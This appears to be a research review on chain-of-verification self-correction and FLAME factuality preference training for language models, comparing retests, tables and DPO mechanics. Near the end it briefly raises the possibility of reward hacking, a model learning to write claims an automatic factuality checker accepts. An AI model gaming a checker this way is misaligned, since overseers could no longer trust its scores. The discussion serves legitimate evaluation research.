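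In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-correction and found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves through prompting alone in general tasks. They treat CoVe as one of the few exceptions. They think it works because an answer made up of several names can be split into parts that are each much easier to check than the whole was to write, and that many real tasks don't have this property. A model can check the dates and places in a biography one by one, but it often can't check an argument or a piece of advice this way.

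Kamoi and colleagues also complain that studies of self-correction seldom compare their methods with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. That complaint applies to these tests, because the baseline made one model call per answer, while factored verification of ten claims makes 13. One could instead use the 13 calls to have the model write 13 lists, then keep the names that recur. This is a version of self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several answers, and it might have removed many of the same errors. The tests don't show whether verification questions improve answers more than other uses of the same computation would.

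An instruction to leave out anything doubtful would have been an even simpler baseline. The baseline prompt for biographies contained three example biographies and nothing about accuracy. On the lists, where precision was the main score, a model can gain by omitting the names less likely to be correct, so a request for caution could have produced part of the improvement without extra computation. Caution could hardly explain the gain on MultiSpanQA, where the model also found more of the right answers. This makes the MultiSpanQA gain in some ways the most convincing of the four, although it was the smallest in relative terms.

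All of the CoVe results come from one model, Llama 65B, whose list drafts were bad enough that even unreliable checks could improve them. A better model makes fewer errors, and a mistaken check is more likely to reject a true statement, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much the same prompts would help a stronger chatbot.

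## Have later tests of factual writing reproduced the gains?

Later tests have mostly not reproduced the gains. When other researchers ran CoVe on long-form questions with newer models, factual scores stayed about the same or fell. No one has yet cleanly replicated the result on list questions, where precision had doubled.

### The retest on Llama 3.1

The most detailed retest is in the working-memory paper by Chen, Li and colleagues. All eight authors worked at FAIR, so the retest is not independent of Meta, though none of them had worked on CoVe. They used CoVe as one of the baselines for their own method, which gave them little reason to tune CoVe carefully. But they did choose factor+revise, the variant that had done best on biographies, and built a second version with retrieval to make the baseline stronger.

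They started with the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1, both trained to follow instructions. They used four sets of long-form questions: LongFact (250 questions about particular things, written by GPT-4), FAVA (141 requests for information), AlpacaFact (241 fact-seeking requests from real users) and Biography (181 requests from the FActScore tests). The table gives VeriScore F1 and the win rate against the 70B model without CoVe.

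| Questions | 70B alone, F1 | 70B with CoVe, F1 | 70B with CoVe, win rate | 8B alone, F1 | 8B with CoVe, F1 | 8B alone, win rate | 8B with CoVe, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 39.3 | 63.1 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 8.8 |
| FAVA | 52.0 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 36.5 | 11.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 33.3 | 65.3 | 51.3 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 37.7 | 31.3 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 24.2 | 13.3 |

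The changes for the 70B model, between −2.5 and +0.6 points, are too small to mean much. Amatya and colleagues found that the evidence source, the value of K and the judge model each affected scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. The 8B model's F1, however, fell on all four sets, by 12 to 19 points on three of them.

CoVe does worse on win rates than on factual scores. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the 70B model's unchecked answers in at least 60% of comparisons on every set. Chen and colleagues did not correct the win rates for length because they thought the usual correction could confound length with hallucination. Part of the loss may therefore reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

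### What a level F1 can hide

Chen and colleagues put the low F1 down to length. They say that CoVe often produced shorter answers, with high precision but much lower recall. Their main results table doesn't separate the two, but the definition of F1 offers a way to test the idea. With S supported claims out of T, and K expected, the formula reduces to

F1 = 2S / (T + K)

as long as S is no larger than K. It follows that deleting a batch of claims raises F1 only if the supported share of the batch is less than half the current F1. For the 70B model's biographies, with an F1 of 37.1%, fewer than 19% of the deleted claims may be supported. A checker has to be quite selective to manage that.

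In the original biography test, Llama 65B wrote 9.3 supported facts out of 16.6 alone and 8.8 out of 12.3 with factor+revise, by FActScore's rough count. The original paper's gain in FActScore was 15.5 points. With K at 43, the value Chen and colleagues set for biographies, F1 would have risen only from 31.2% to 31.8%. That 0.6-point gain happens to match the change in the retest. With K at 20, as in Amatya and colleagues' study, the gain would be 3.7 points. The calculation is crude because FActScore and VeriScore split text differently and consult different evidence. Still, the retest's flat F1 for the 70B model could conceal a large rise in precision, so it doesn't prove that the checks did nothing.

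The 8B model's result can't be defended this way. On LongFact, where K was 55, an answer with 75% precision needs about 30 supported claims to score 63.1. An answer that scores 44.1 has only about 16 if all its claims are correct. The 8B model seems to have lost nearly half of its correct claims.

### Biographies outside Meta

Checking whether precision rose requires a study that reports both precision and the number of facts. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), from Xiamen University and Tencent AI Lab, reports both. It uses CoVe as a baseline on the 183 FActScore biographies, with two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying precision by the number of facts.

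| Model | Precision | Facts per biography | Right, roughly | Wrong, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53.2 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| with CoVe | 54.8 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 63.1 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| with CoVe | 64.0 | 16.5 | 10.6 | 5.9 |

Neither gain in precision is statistically significant. The answers got shorter, as in the FAIR retest, but hardly more accurate. With the 7B model, about half of the seven lost facts were correct, roughly what random deletion would produce. With the 70B model, nearly 60% of the lost facts were correct. Wang and colleagues' description of CoVe matches the factored variant, which has no separate comparison step. In the original test, that variant gained 7.8 points, and only a little over a third of the facts it lost were correct.

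This is the best independent evidence on biographies, and it counts against CoVe. But the researchers were promoting a rival method, which is also a weakness of the FAIR retest.

The rival method, self-endorsement, bears on whether verification questions are a good use of extra computation. The model writes several biographies of the same person and splits each into facts. It then checks every fact against the other biographies and writes a final version from the facts that enough of them support. With ten drafts, precision reached 67.7% for the 7B model and 73.1% for the 70B model, but each biography contained about two fewer facts.

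The comparison with ten drafts is hardly fair to CoVe, because ten drafts require some 1,500 separate checks. Even so, CoVe was a poor use of computation, in this study at least. Two drafts brought the 70B model to 70.4%. With about 20 facts in each, that takes around 45 model calls, about as many as factor+revise with 20 questions. Simply asking the 70B model to refine its draft, which takes one extra call, gave 64.9% and kept all its facts.

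A third paper, *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), tests a close relative of CoVe. It lists CoVe's 71.4 on biographies beside its own results, but this isn't a replication, because that score and the 55.9 for Llama 65B are copied from Dhuliawala and colleagues. EVER's method stops after each sentence, turns its dates, places and other details into yes/no questions, and has the model answer them from memory. The model corrects the sentence before it writes the next one, which should keep an early error from leading to more.

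| Model | FActScore alone | FActScore with EVER, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 65B | 55.9 (copied) | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 |

Checking from memory can therefore raise precision in chat models, but the table doesn't include counts of facts, so some of the gain may again come from stating fewer facts. The largest gain, 17 points, is for Llama 65B, which the original CoVe tests also used. That figure is weak evidence because it compares a copied score with a new one, and the two papers used different automatic checkers. Still, it fits Wang and colleagues' result and suggests that self-checking may work better for a model that has only been pretrained than for one that can follow instructions.

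The unaided scores also differ so much between papers that only the change within a study is informative. Llama 2 7B Chat has a precision of 53.2% in Wang and colleagues' study and 36.8% in Kang and colleagues', although both used the same 183 people. Llama 2 70B Chat has 63.1% in Wang and colleagues' study and 41.3% in the original CoVe paper, where its biographies contained three times as many facts.

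### Why the gains may have disappeared

The retest's F1 was low partly because the answers were shorter. Shorter answers can't explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no change in precision, so something else must have changed since the first tests.

One possible reason for the missing gains is the prompt. Chen and colleagues ended every request with an instruction that began "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible". This raises K, which increases the penalty for a short answer, and it may also push the model past what it knows. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that long answers lose accuracy mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well ("facts exhaustion"), and less because early errors cause later ones. Self-checking is weakest on the less familiar facts that remain. But Wang and colleagues used the bare request "Tell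 me a bio of" and found no real gain either. The instruction probably lowered CoVe's F1 but wasn't the main reason for the missing gains. The size of its effect is unknown because every system in the retest received it.

Another possible explanation is that newer models make fewer mistakes, which leaves CoVe less to correct. If that were the only reason, the 8B model should have gained more than the 70B model, or at least lost less, but it lost far more. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models had nearly the same F1 without CoVe on three of the four sets. They differed more in how well they could carry out a long procedure than in how good their drafts were. Wang and colleagues' 7B model is a better test, because nearly half of its facts were wrong and CoVe still helped it little.

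Differences in implementation might also explain the results. Chen and colleagues adapted a third-party implementation from GitHub, and Wang and colleagues wrote theirs from the published description. The original prompts had three worked examples, chosen for a model that could not follow instructions. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark that includes CoVe, uses plain instructions, and its first prompt asks for a concise answer. Small changes in wording could matter a good deal in a method with so many steps. None of these studies ran the original prompts and a later version on the same model, so the data can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model.

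Another explanation, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, is that models are bad at the last step, writing a text that contains everything that passed the checks and nothing else. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) tested this skill by itself in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*. They gave models a list of claims, asked for a text that included all of them and added no others, and scored the result with an F1 in which additions lower precision and omissions lower recall.

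On biographies with about 50 claims each, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.1. GPT-4o did best of the existing models at 91.9, but it produced a perfect text for fewer than 8% of the biographies. So a small model can answer every verification question correctly and still omit or invent a lot of information when it combines those answers into the final text.

This fits the pattern of the losses. Llama 3.1 8B is the model that did so badly in the FAIR retest, and in Wang and colleagues' study the 7B model lost 42% of its facts while the 70B model lost 18%. It probably explains much of why the smaller models did so much worse, but it does not explain why the larger ones failed to gain.

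### Does it help to look things up?

Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested that a model could use retrieval to answer the verification questions. Chen and colleagues tried this and compared it with plain retrieval, in which the model reads ten passages before writing. The table shows F1 for the 70B model.

| Questions | Alone | CoVe | CoVe with retrieval | Plain retrieval | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
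| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| FAVA | 52.0 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |

Adding retrieval to CoVe improved it slightly on each set, but retrieval alone beat the combination every time, including with the 8B model. Retrieval alone also uses much less compute, since it needs only one model call. It probably does better because passages retrieved before the draft can supply facts the model didn't have, while those retrieved during the checks mostly confirm or remove what is already there. *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (2024) also applied CoVe to questions with retrieved documents, and found that the improvement varied with the dataset.

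The 8B results also suggest that the rewriting is at fault. With passages to consult, the small model should have answered its verification questions more accurately, but on three of the four sets it still scored about 10 to 12 points below its own unchecked answers. Bad answers to the verification questions therefore can't be the main problem.

The working-memory method, which Chen and colleagues call EWE, avoids a final rewrite altogether. It starts with retrieved passages and keeps them in a small memory that the model consults as it chooses each word. As the model writes, the method pauses repeatedly:

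1. It uses the question and the newest sentence to fetch further passages from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages.
2. At longer intervals, it also splits the newest sentence into claims, searches Google for each, and has a second model decide whether the results support them.
3. If a claim fails, the correct information goes into the memory. The model deletes the sentence and writes it again.
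4. New items push out the oldest ones, and the model carries on.

In EWE, the model corrects each sentence before writing anything that builds on it, and does not change sentences that pass the check. This may be why EWE's answers did about as well as the unaided model's. With the 70B model, EWE's win rates were all within half a percentage point of 50%, while those for CoVe with retrieval were between 23% and 32%.

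With the 70B model, EWE scored 0.9 to 5.9 F1 points higher than plain retrieval. Some of that lead may arise because EWE uses VeriScore's own checking models and search engine while it writes, and the human check of the scores was too small to rule this out. EWE also depends on outside evidence at every step, so its results are weak evidence about whether a model can check itself.

### Are list questions a special case?

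There are reasons to expect CoVe to do better on lists. Kamoi and colleagues sorted studies of self-correction by which of three things each could establish: whether a model can improve its own best answer without outside help, whether it can do so with help such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and whether the corrected answer beats what other methods would produce with similar computation. They specify the "best" answer because many studies started with a needlessly weak prompt and then counted repairing the result as an improvement.

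When a model has no outside help, they make an exception only for tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as CoVe's list questions. When it has help, they add tasks such as programming, where running the code gives reliable feedback, and tasks where the draft suggests searches that the question alone would not. Training a model to give feedback widens the range of tasks further, though many of the studies they reviewed needed more than 100,000 training examples.

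A biography is harder to correct than a list because the model has to put dozens of claims back into prose instead of just deleting a wrong name. This could explain why the method might work on lists but fail on long answers.

However, the survey is an argument about the original results, not a new test of them. It also wrongly gives CoVe's main model as Google's PaLM 540B, when Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B.

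None of the later studies described here repeats the original tests on the Wikidata or Wiki-Category lists, or on the 418 MultiSpanQA questions. Two papers that seem to offer related evidence are best set aside. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) reports tests on engineering questions, including an "Engineering Edition" of MultiSpanQA. It gives FActScores of 55.9 for CoVe, 60.8 for retrieval and 71.4 for a combination of the two. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported exactly the same scores on biographies, in that order, for Llama 65B alone, with joint CoVe and with factor+revise. Both papers also report a headline improvement of 28%. Joseph doesn't explain the match, and a coincidence across different tasks and systems is hard to believe, so the numbers shouldn't be used as evidence.

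The other paper, *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025), describes a method similar to CoVe and reports gains on every task, but its introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results".

He and colleagues come closest to repeating the original test on list questions. Their team was mostly outside Meta, at the University of Washington, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI, though one member, Luke Zettlemoyer, also co-wrote the FAIR retest. They asked for people with a given occupation born in a given place, as in the original, and added QAMParI, another set of questions that each have several answers.

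Llama 3.3 70B wrote the draft and the verification questions, then answered each question several times and kept the majority answer. A smaller model turned the claims that passed into a final answer. For the birthplace questions, the researchers checked the final answer's claims against Google results instead of a database.

| Model that wrote the final answer | Birthplace precision | QAMParI F1 |
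|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with no draft or checks | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from checked claims | 65.9 | 13.5 |
| Hermes 3 8B, from checked claims | 53.4 | 12.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, from checked claims | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| Ministral 8B, from checked claims | 83.7 | 15.3 |
| PIC-LM 8B, from checked claims | 86.0 | 22.6 |

The rise from 19.4% to 65.9% is not a clean replication, because the two rows differ in more than the checks. The first row shows an 8B model working alone, while in the second a model almost nine times its size did the drafting and checking, and voting was added. The larger model would probably have written a better list without any verification, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from CoVe.

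The differences among the lower rows are easier to interpret because those models all worked from the output of the same first three steps. Their precision still ranged from 53% to 86%. PIC-LM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues had trained to stick to the claims it was given, scored highest. The ordinary version scored 20 points lower with the same input.

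## How does factuality-aware preference training work, and what did it gain?

Factuality training is meant to make a model's first draft more accurate, so that one model call is enough, whereas chain-of-verification repairs the draft afterwards. FAIR's first attempt, FLAME, cut the number of false claims in long answers by 17% to 26% compared with ordinary training, without reducing the number of correct ones. About half of the claims in FLAME's answers still failed the factuality check.

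### The pilot on biographies

Lin and colleagues began with a small experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 7B, without fine-tuning. They gave the model five example biographies in the prompt and had it write ten biographies for each of 495 people. They then made a second set the same way, but also gave the model ten retrieved Wikipedia passages each time. The second set was much more accurate, so it looked like the better training material.

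The table shows how models trained on each set did on 183 other people. Only the model in the second row was given documents during the test.

| Model | Training texts | FActScore | Right facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Its own | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Retrieval-based | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
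| DPO | Its own, more accurate preferred to less accurate | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-based preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The 2.2-point gap for SFT on 183 biographies could easily be noise. The lack of any gain matters more, because SFT trained the model on texts 16 points more accurate than its own. The 18-point gap for DPO is far too large to be noise.

The two DPO runs differ in what the model can learn from the preference pairs, as well as in the source of the preferred text. When both texts in a pair come from the same model and prompt, they differ mainly in accuracy. If the preferred text always comes from a model given documents, DPO reinforces anything that sets such texts apart, including their wording and the kind of detail they give. The resulting model wrote about 48 claims per biography, although neither set of training texts averaged more than 37.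 It seems to have learned to produce specific detail without the documents that made the detail accurate.

### Why more accurate texts made the model less accurate

Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-based texts did harm because they contained facts that were new to the model. A model imitating such a text has to produce claims it has no basis for, and it may keep doing so when no documents are available.

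*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, is the most careful test of this idea. The researchers sorted short factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They had the model answer each question 170 times, with varied examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then trained the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

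The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them it got worse at other questions. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. So learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had reliably got right before training, compared with 96% when training stopped early. There was also some harm, though less, on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

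Gekhman and colleagues cite FLAME's pilot as support for their finding, but the two results are less consistent than that suggests. In their experiments, unknown facts did almost no harm to PaLM 2-S if training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data. Lin and colleagues report 500 training steps of 32 examples for SFT, which is only about three passes through the pilot's biographies. Passes aren't strictly comparable between models, but Llama 2 had probably not memorised many new facts by then.

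A second study, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024; a different Kang from the lead author of EVER), proposes a mechanism that doesn't require memorisation. It suggests that a model learns a default response for questions it can't answer, and that this default resembles the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. The study tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions shifted towards B and C, but it still tended to choose the right letter on familiar ones.

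They found the same with open questions. When the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity. By this account, training a model on detailed biographies of people it barely knows teaches it to write in similar detail about other unfamiliar people.

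Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) have since argued for a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the earlier effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost about 15 points on facts they had known. They then taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points for the realistic names, but by no more than four for the codes. If the model were simply learning to guess, both should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly damage stored facts about similar things.

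Their evidence for this interference is strong, but interference explains little of what happened in FLAME's pilot. Forgetting turns correct facts into wrong ones, so the number of correct facts should fall by about as much as the number of wrong ones rises. The worst model in the pilot had 1.7 fewer correct facts per biography than the pretrained model and 12.9 more wrong ones. Most of the new errors were therefore additions, which fits a learned habit of supplying detail better than forgetting does. Both explanations can be true, since they account for different errors.

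How well the model already knows a fact also matters. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, 2024) found that training on well-known facts made models more accurate, while training on poorly remembered ones made them fail questions they could otherwise answer. But PaLM 2-S reached 43.6% accuracy after training on facts it recalled only sometimes, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it always recalled.

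Researchers at Huawei report in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that hallucination rose when all the training facts in one category of knowledge were new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Adding a little familiar material late in training reversed much of the increase. Meta has applied the general lesson beyond FLAME. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 kept its instruction-training examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

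### How FLAME trains a model

Chatbots get many requests besides biographies, and accuracy is not the main concern in all of them. Lin and colleagues contrast a request for a brief history of coffee with one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. FLAME therefore treats factual requests differently from others in both SFT and DPO. The main experiments used Llama 2 70B, again in its pretrained form.

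1. **Sort the requests.** The researchers started with 3,200 requests from Open Assistant, a public dataset with answers written by people. They asked an ordinary SFT model whether each request needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It said yes to 1,013 of them.
2. **Choose the SFT answers.** For the other 2,187 requests, they kept the human answers. For the factual ones, they had the pretrained model write ten answers, after showing it five similar requests with human answers.
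3. **Build helpfulness pairs.** The SFT model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new requests and graded them itself from 1 to 5. The best and worst answers to a request became a pair, which gave 18,603 pairs.
4. **Build factuality pairs.** For factual requests, a separate program split the same answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims became a pair, unless their helpfulness grades differed by more than half a point. This gave 4,211 pairs.
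5. **Train with DPO on both sets.** The training sampled evenly from the two, so the factuality pairs had much more influence than their number suggests.

The second step uses the pretrained model's own answers because human experts' answers might teach the model to go beyond what it learned in pretraining. Nobody checks the pretrained model's answers at this stage, and many contain errors, so the step does not teach accuracy. Selection for accuracy begins only with the factuality pairs.

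Gekhman and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. But the model answered fewer than 60% of the questions. A refusal is also a poor substitute for a long answer that the model could get partly right, and FLAME's approach lets the model keep the correct parts.

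### What DPO rewards

DPO comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one pair of answers to the same request, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(w) / π_ref(w) ] − β log[ π(l) / π_ref(l) ] )

- w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one.
- π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, word fragment by word fragment.
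- π_ref(w) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference. FLAME used 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as it was and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, σ(0.46) is 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. With a larger β, a smaller change in the model would give the same loss.

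The formula follows from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise a reward r while subtracting a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + C

where C is the same for every answer to a given request. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people prefer w to l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). C cancels in the subtraction, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. DPO therefore needs no separate model to predict rewards, and no fresh answers during training. Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

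For factuality, the main weakness is that each pair carries only one judgement about two whole answers. Suppose the preferred biography has 12 correct claims and 8 false ones, while the rejected one has 9 correct and 11 false. The loss rewards the model for making the whole preferred text more likely, including its 8 false claims. The model can learn to avoid false claims only because they appear more often in the rejected answers over thousands of pairs.

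### What FLAME gained

Lin and colleagues compared FLAME with a standard procedure that used human answers for all of the SFT and only helpfulness pairs for DPO. They measured FActScore on the 183 biographies and on AlpacaFact and FAVA, the sets of factual requests that FAIR later reused to retest chain-of-verification. The numbers in brackets are the average counts of right and wrong facts per answer. The win rate is against the model from standard SFT and DPO, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo on 805 general requests.

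| Model | Biography | FAVA | AlpacaFact | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 27.1 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 50.0 |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) | 29.1 |
| FLAME SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 55.0 (25.4 / 22.0) | 43.9 (21.6 / 28.8) | 50.4 |
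| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 33.2 (23.4 / 43.6) | 47.5 (28.0 / 31.3) | 39.3 (22.3 / 36.4) | 66.2 |

FLAME beat the standard procedure by 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on AlpacaFact and 6.0 on FAVA. More encouragingly, each answer had between 4.6 and 9.1 fewer wrong facts and about one more right fact. Chain-of-verification had improved precision mostly by shortening answers, which often removed correct facts. FLAME's answers were also somewhat shorter, with 7% to 14% fewer claims, but the claims it removed were wrong.

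FLAME was about as helpful as the standard model, with a win rate of 51.2%. Over 805 comparisons, chance alone could move that figure by more than three points in either direction.

The table also shows that ordinary DPO, applied after standard SFT, added 3.5 right facts to the average biography but 8.2 wrong ones. The model that graded the answers for helpfulness favoured long, detailed ones, and it had no documents to check the details against. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta trained on proprietary data, had the highest win rate in the table but also the most wrong facts on all three sets.

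Changing the SFT answers produced most of FLAME's gain on biographies (4.0 of 5.6 points), while the factuality pairs produced about two-thirds of the gain on AlpacaFact and FAVA. This may be because the SFT change affected only about a thousand requests, and biography requests resemble those more closely than many AlpacaFact and FAVA questions do.

### Does it matter which requests count as factual?

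Lin and colleagues also trained models without sorting the requests. For SFT, each request had both human and self-written answers, and they chose between them at random during training. For DPO, they started from standard SFT and made factuality pairs from all requests. The SFT win rates are against the standard SFT model, and the DPO win rates are against standard SFT and DPO.

| Training | Sorting | Biography | Right / wrong | Win rate |
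|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 48.4 | 20.5 / 21.4 | 47.6 |
| SFT | Requests | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 51.2 |
| DPO | None | 46.8 | 21.7 / 25.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO | Requests | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO | Requests and sentences | 42.9 | 25.5 / 36.8 | 51.3 |

The paper calls the identification of factual requests "the key to factual alignment", but judging by its figures, sorting requests this way matters mainly for helpfulness. The DPO model trained without sorting had a FActScore about two points higher but lost more of its comparisons, presumably because a model trained to be strictly factual about everything writes worse stories. Training on factuality pairs alone lowered the win rate further, to 40.8%, though it raised FActScore on biographies to 47.1.

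The last row shows how sensitive the method is. Sentences such as "Of course" contain nothing to check, so the researchers tried having a model remove them before scoring. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, and the biographies had slightly more wrong facts than after standard training, even though removing these sentences should have made the scores more accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to errors by the model that sorted the sentences.

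Keeping helpfulness and factuality in separate preference pairs mattered less. When the researchers added the two scores and built pairs from the total, FActScore went from 44.9 to 45.1 and the win rate from 51.7% to 50.1%, and neither difference is meaningful. This result is useful for online reinforcement learning, where each answer usually needs a single score.

### How good is the gain?

FLAME recovered about half of the accuracy that the model had lost in standard training, but its biographies were still less accurate than those of the pretrained Llama 2 70B it started from. With five example biographies in the prompt, the pretrained model scored 53.1, against FLAME's 47.9.

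That comparison puts FLAME at a disadvantage because the pretrained model's biographies contained far fewer claims. They had 15.3 right facts and 13.5 wrong ones, compared with 25.9 and 28.5 for FLAME. Of the roughly 26 extra claims in FLAME's biographies, about 41% were right. A model tends to generate its most reliable facts first, so the pretrained model's accuracy might also have dropped below 50% if its biographies had been as long. An F1 score would reverse the order. With K at 43, as in FAIR's later tests of biographies, FLAME would get about 53, the standard procedure 48 and the pretrained model 43. These are rough conversions from average counts, but they show that the pretrained model leads only when the measure ignores detail.

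The factuality scores used in training are a more serious concern. Lin and colleagues tested their checker on answers in which people had marked the errors. When the answers were ranked by number of errors, the correlation between the checker's ranking and the human one was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. A noisy checker can still be useful when it only has to choose the best and worst of four answers, but in many of the training pairs the answer labeled more factual was probably the less factual one.

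The checker also resembles the test, since both rely on a Llama model and Wikipedia passages. A model could therefore learn to write claims that this kind of checker tends to accept. Lin and colleagues did no large-scale manual check of the final answers, and they say the risk of reward hacking is unknown. Reward hacking can't explain the whole gain, though, because the SFT stage accounts for most of the improvement on biographies and never used the checker.

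The paper gives no error bars, but the gains appear on all three sets, and the factuality pairs helped whether the model started from standard SFT or from FLAME's version. It is reasonable to infer a real improvement of about five points. The improvement is specific to long answers, as scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed (69.1% against 69.3% on MMLU). It may also be specific to a light training procedure. The standard model was a much weaker chatbot than Llama 2 70B Chat, and Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether accuracy and helpfulness would conflict in larger-scale training.

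### An earlier method with larger gains

FLAME's factuality pairs build on work at Stanford. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers to each request, scored them automatically and used DPO to favour the more accurate answer in every pair. They tried two kinds of score, FActScore and a measure of confidence that used no outside evidence. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

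The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. "Correct" is the share of claims that were right, and the brackets again give right and wrong facts per answer.

| Model | Biographies, correct | Medical questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% (12.2 / 5.2) | 63.5% (11.8 / 6.8) |
| DPO, scored by FActScore | 89.5% (17.1 / 2.0) | 78.3% (12.5 / 3.5) |
| DPO, scored by confidence | 84.6% (11.3 / 2.1) | 70.4% (11.4 / 4.8) |
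| Llama 2 7B Chat | 74.8% (19.0 / 6.4) | 63.6% (9.6 / 5.5) |

When FActScore guided the training, biographies scored 19 points higher, with fewer than half as many wrong facts and five more correct ones. People who checked the Llama 1 version's biographies against Wikipedia confirmed the improvement, finding that the share of correct facts had risen from 58% to 85%. FLAME has no comparable human check.

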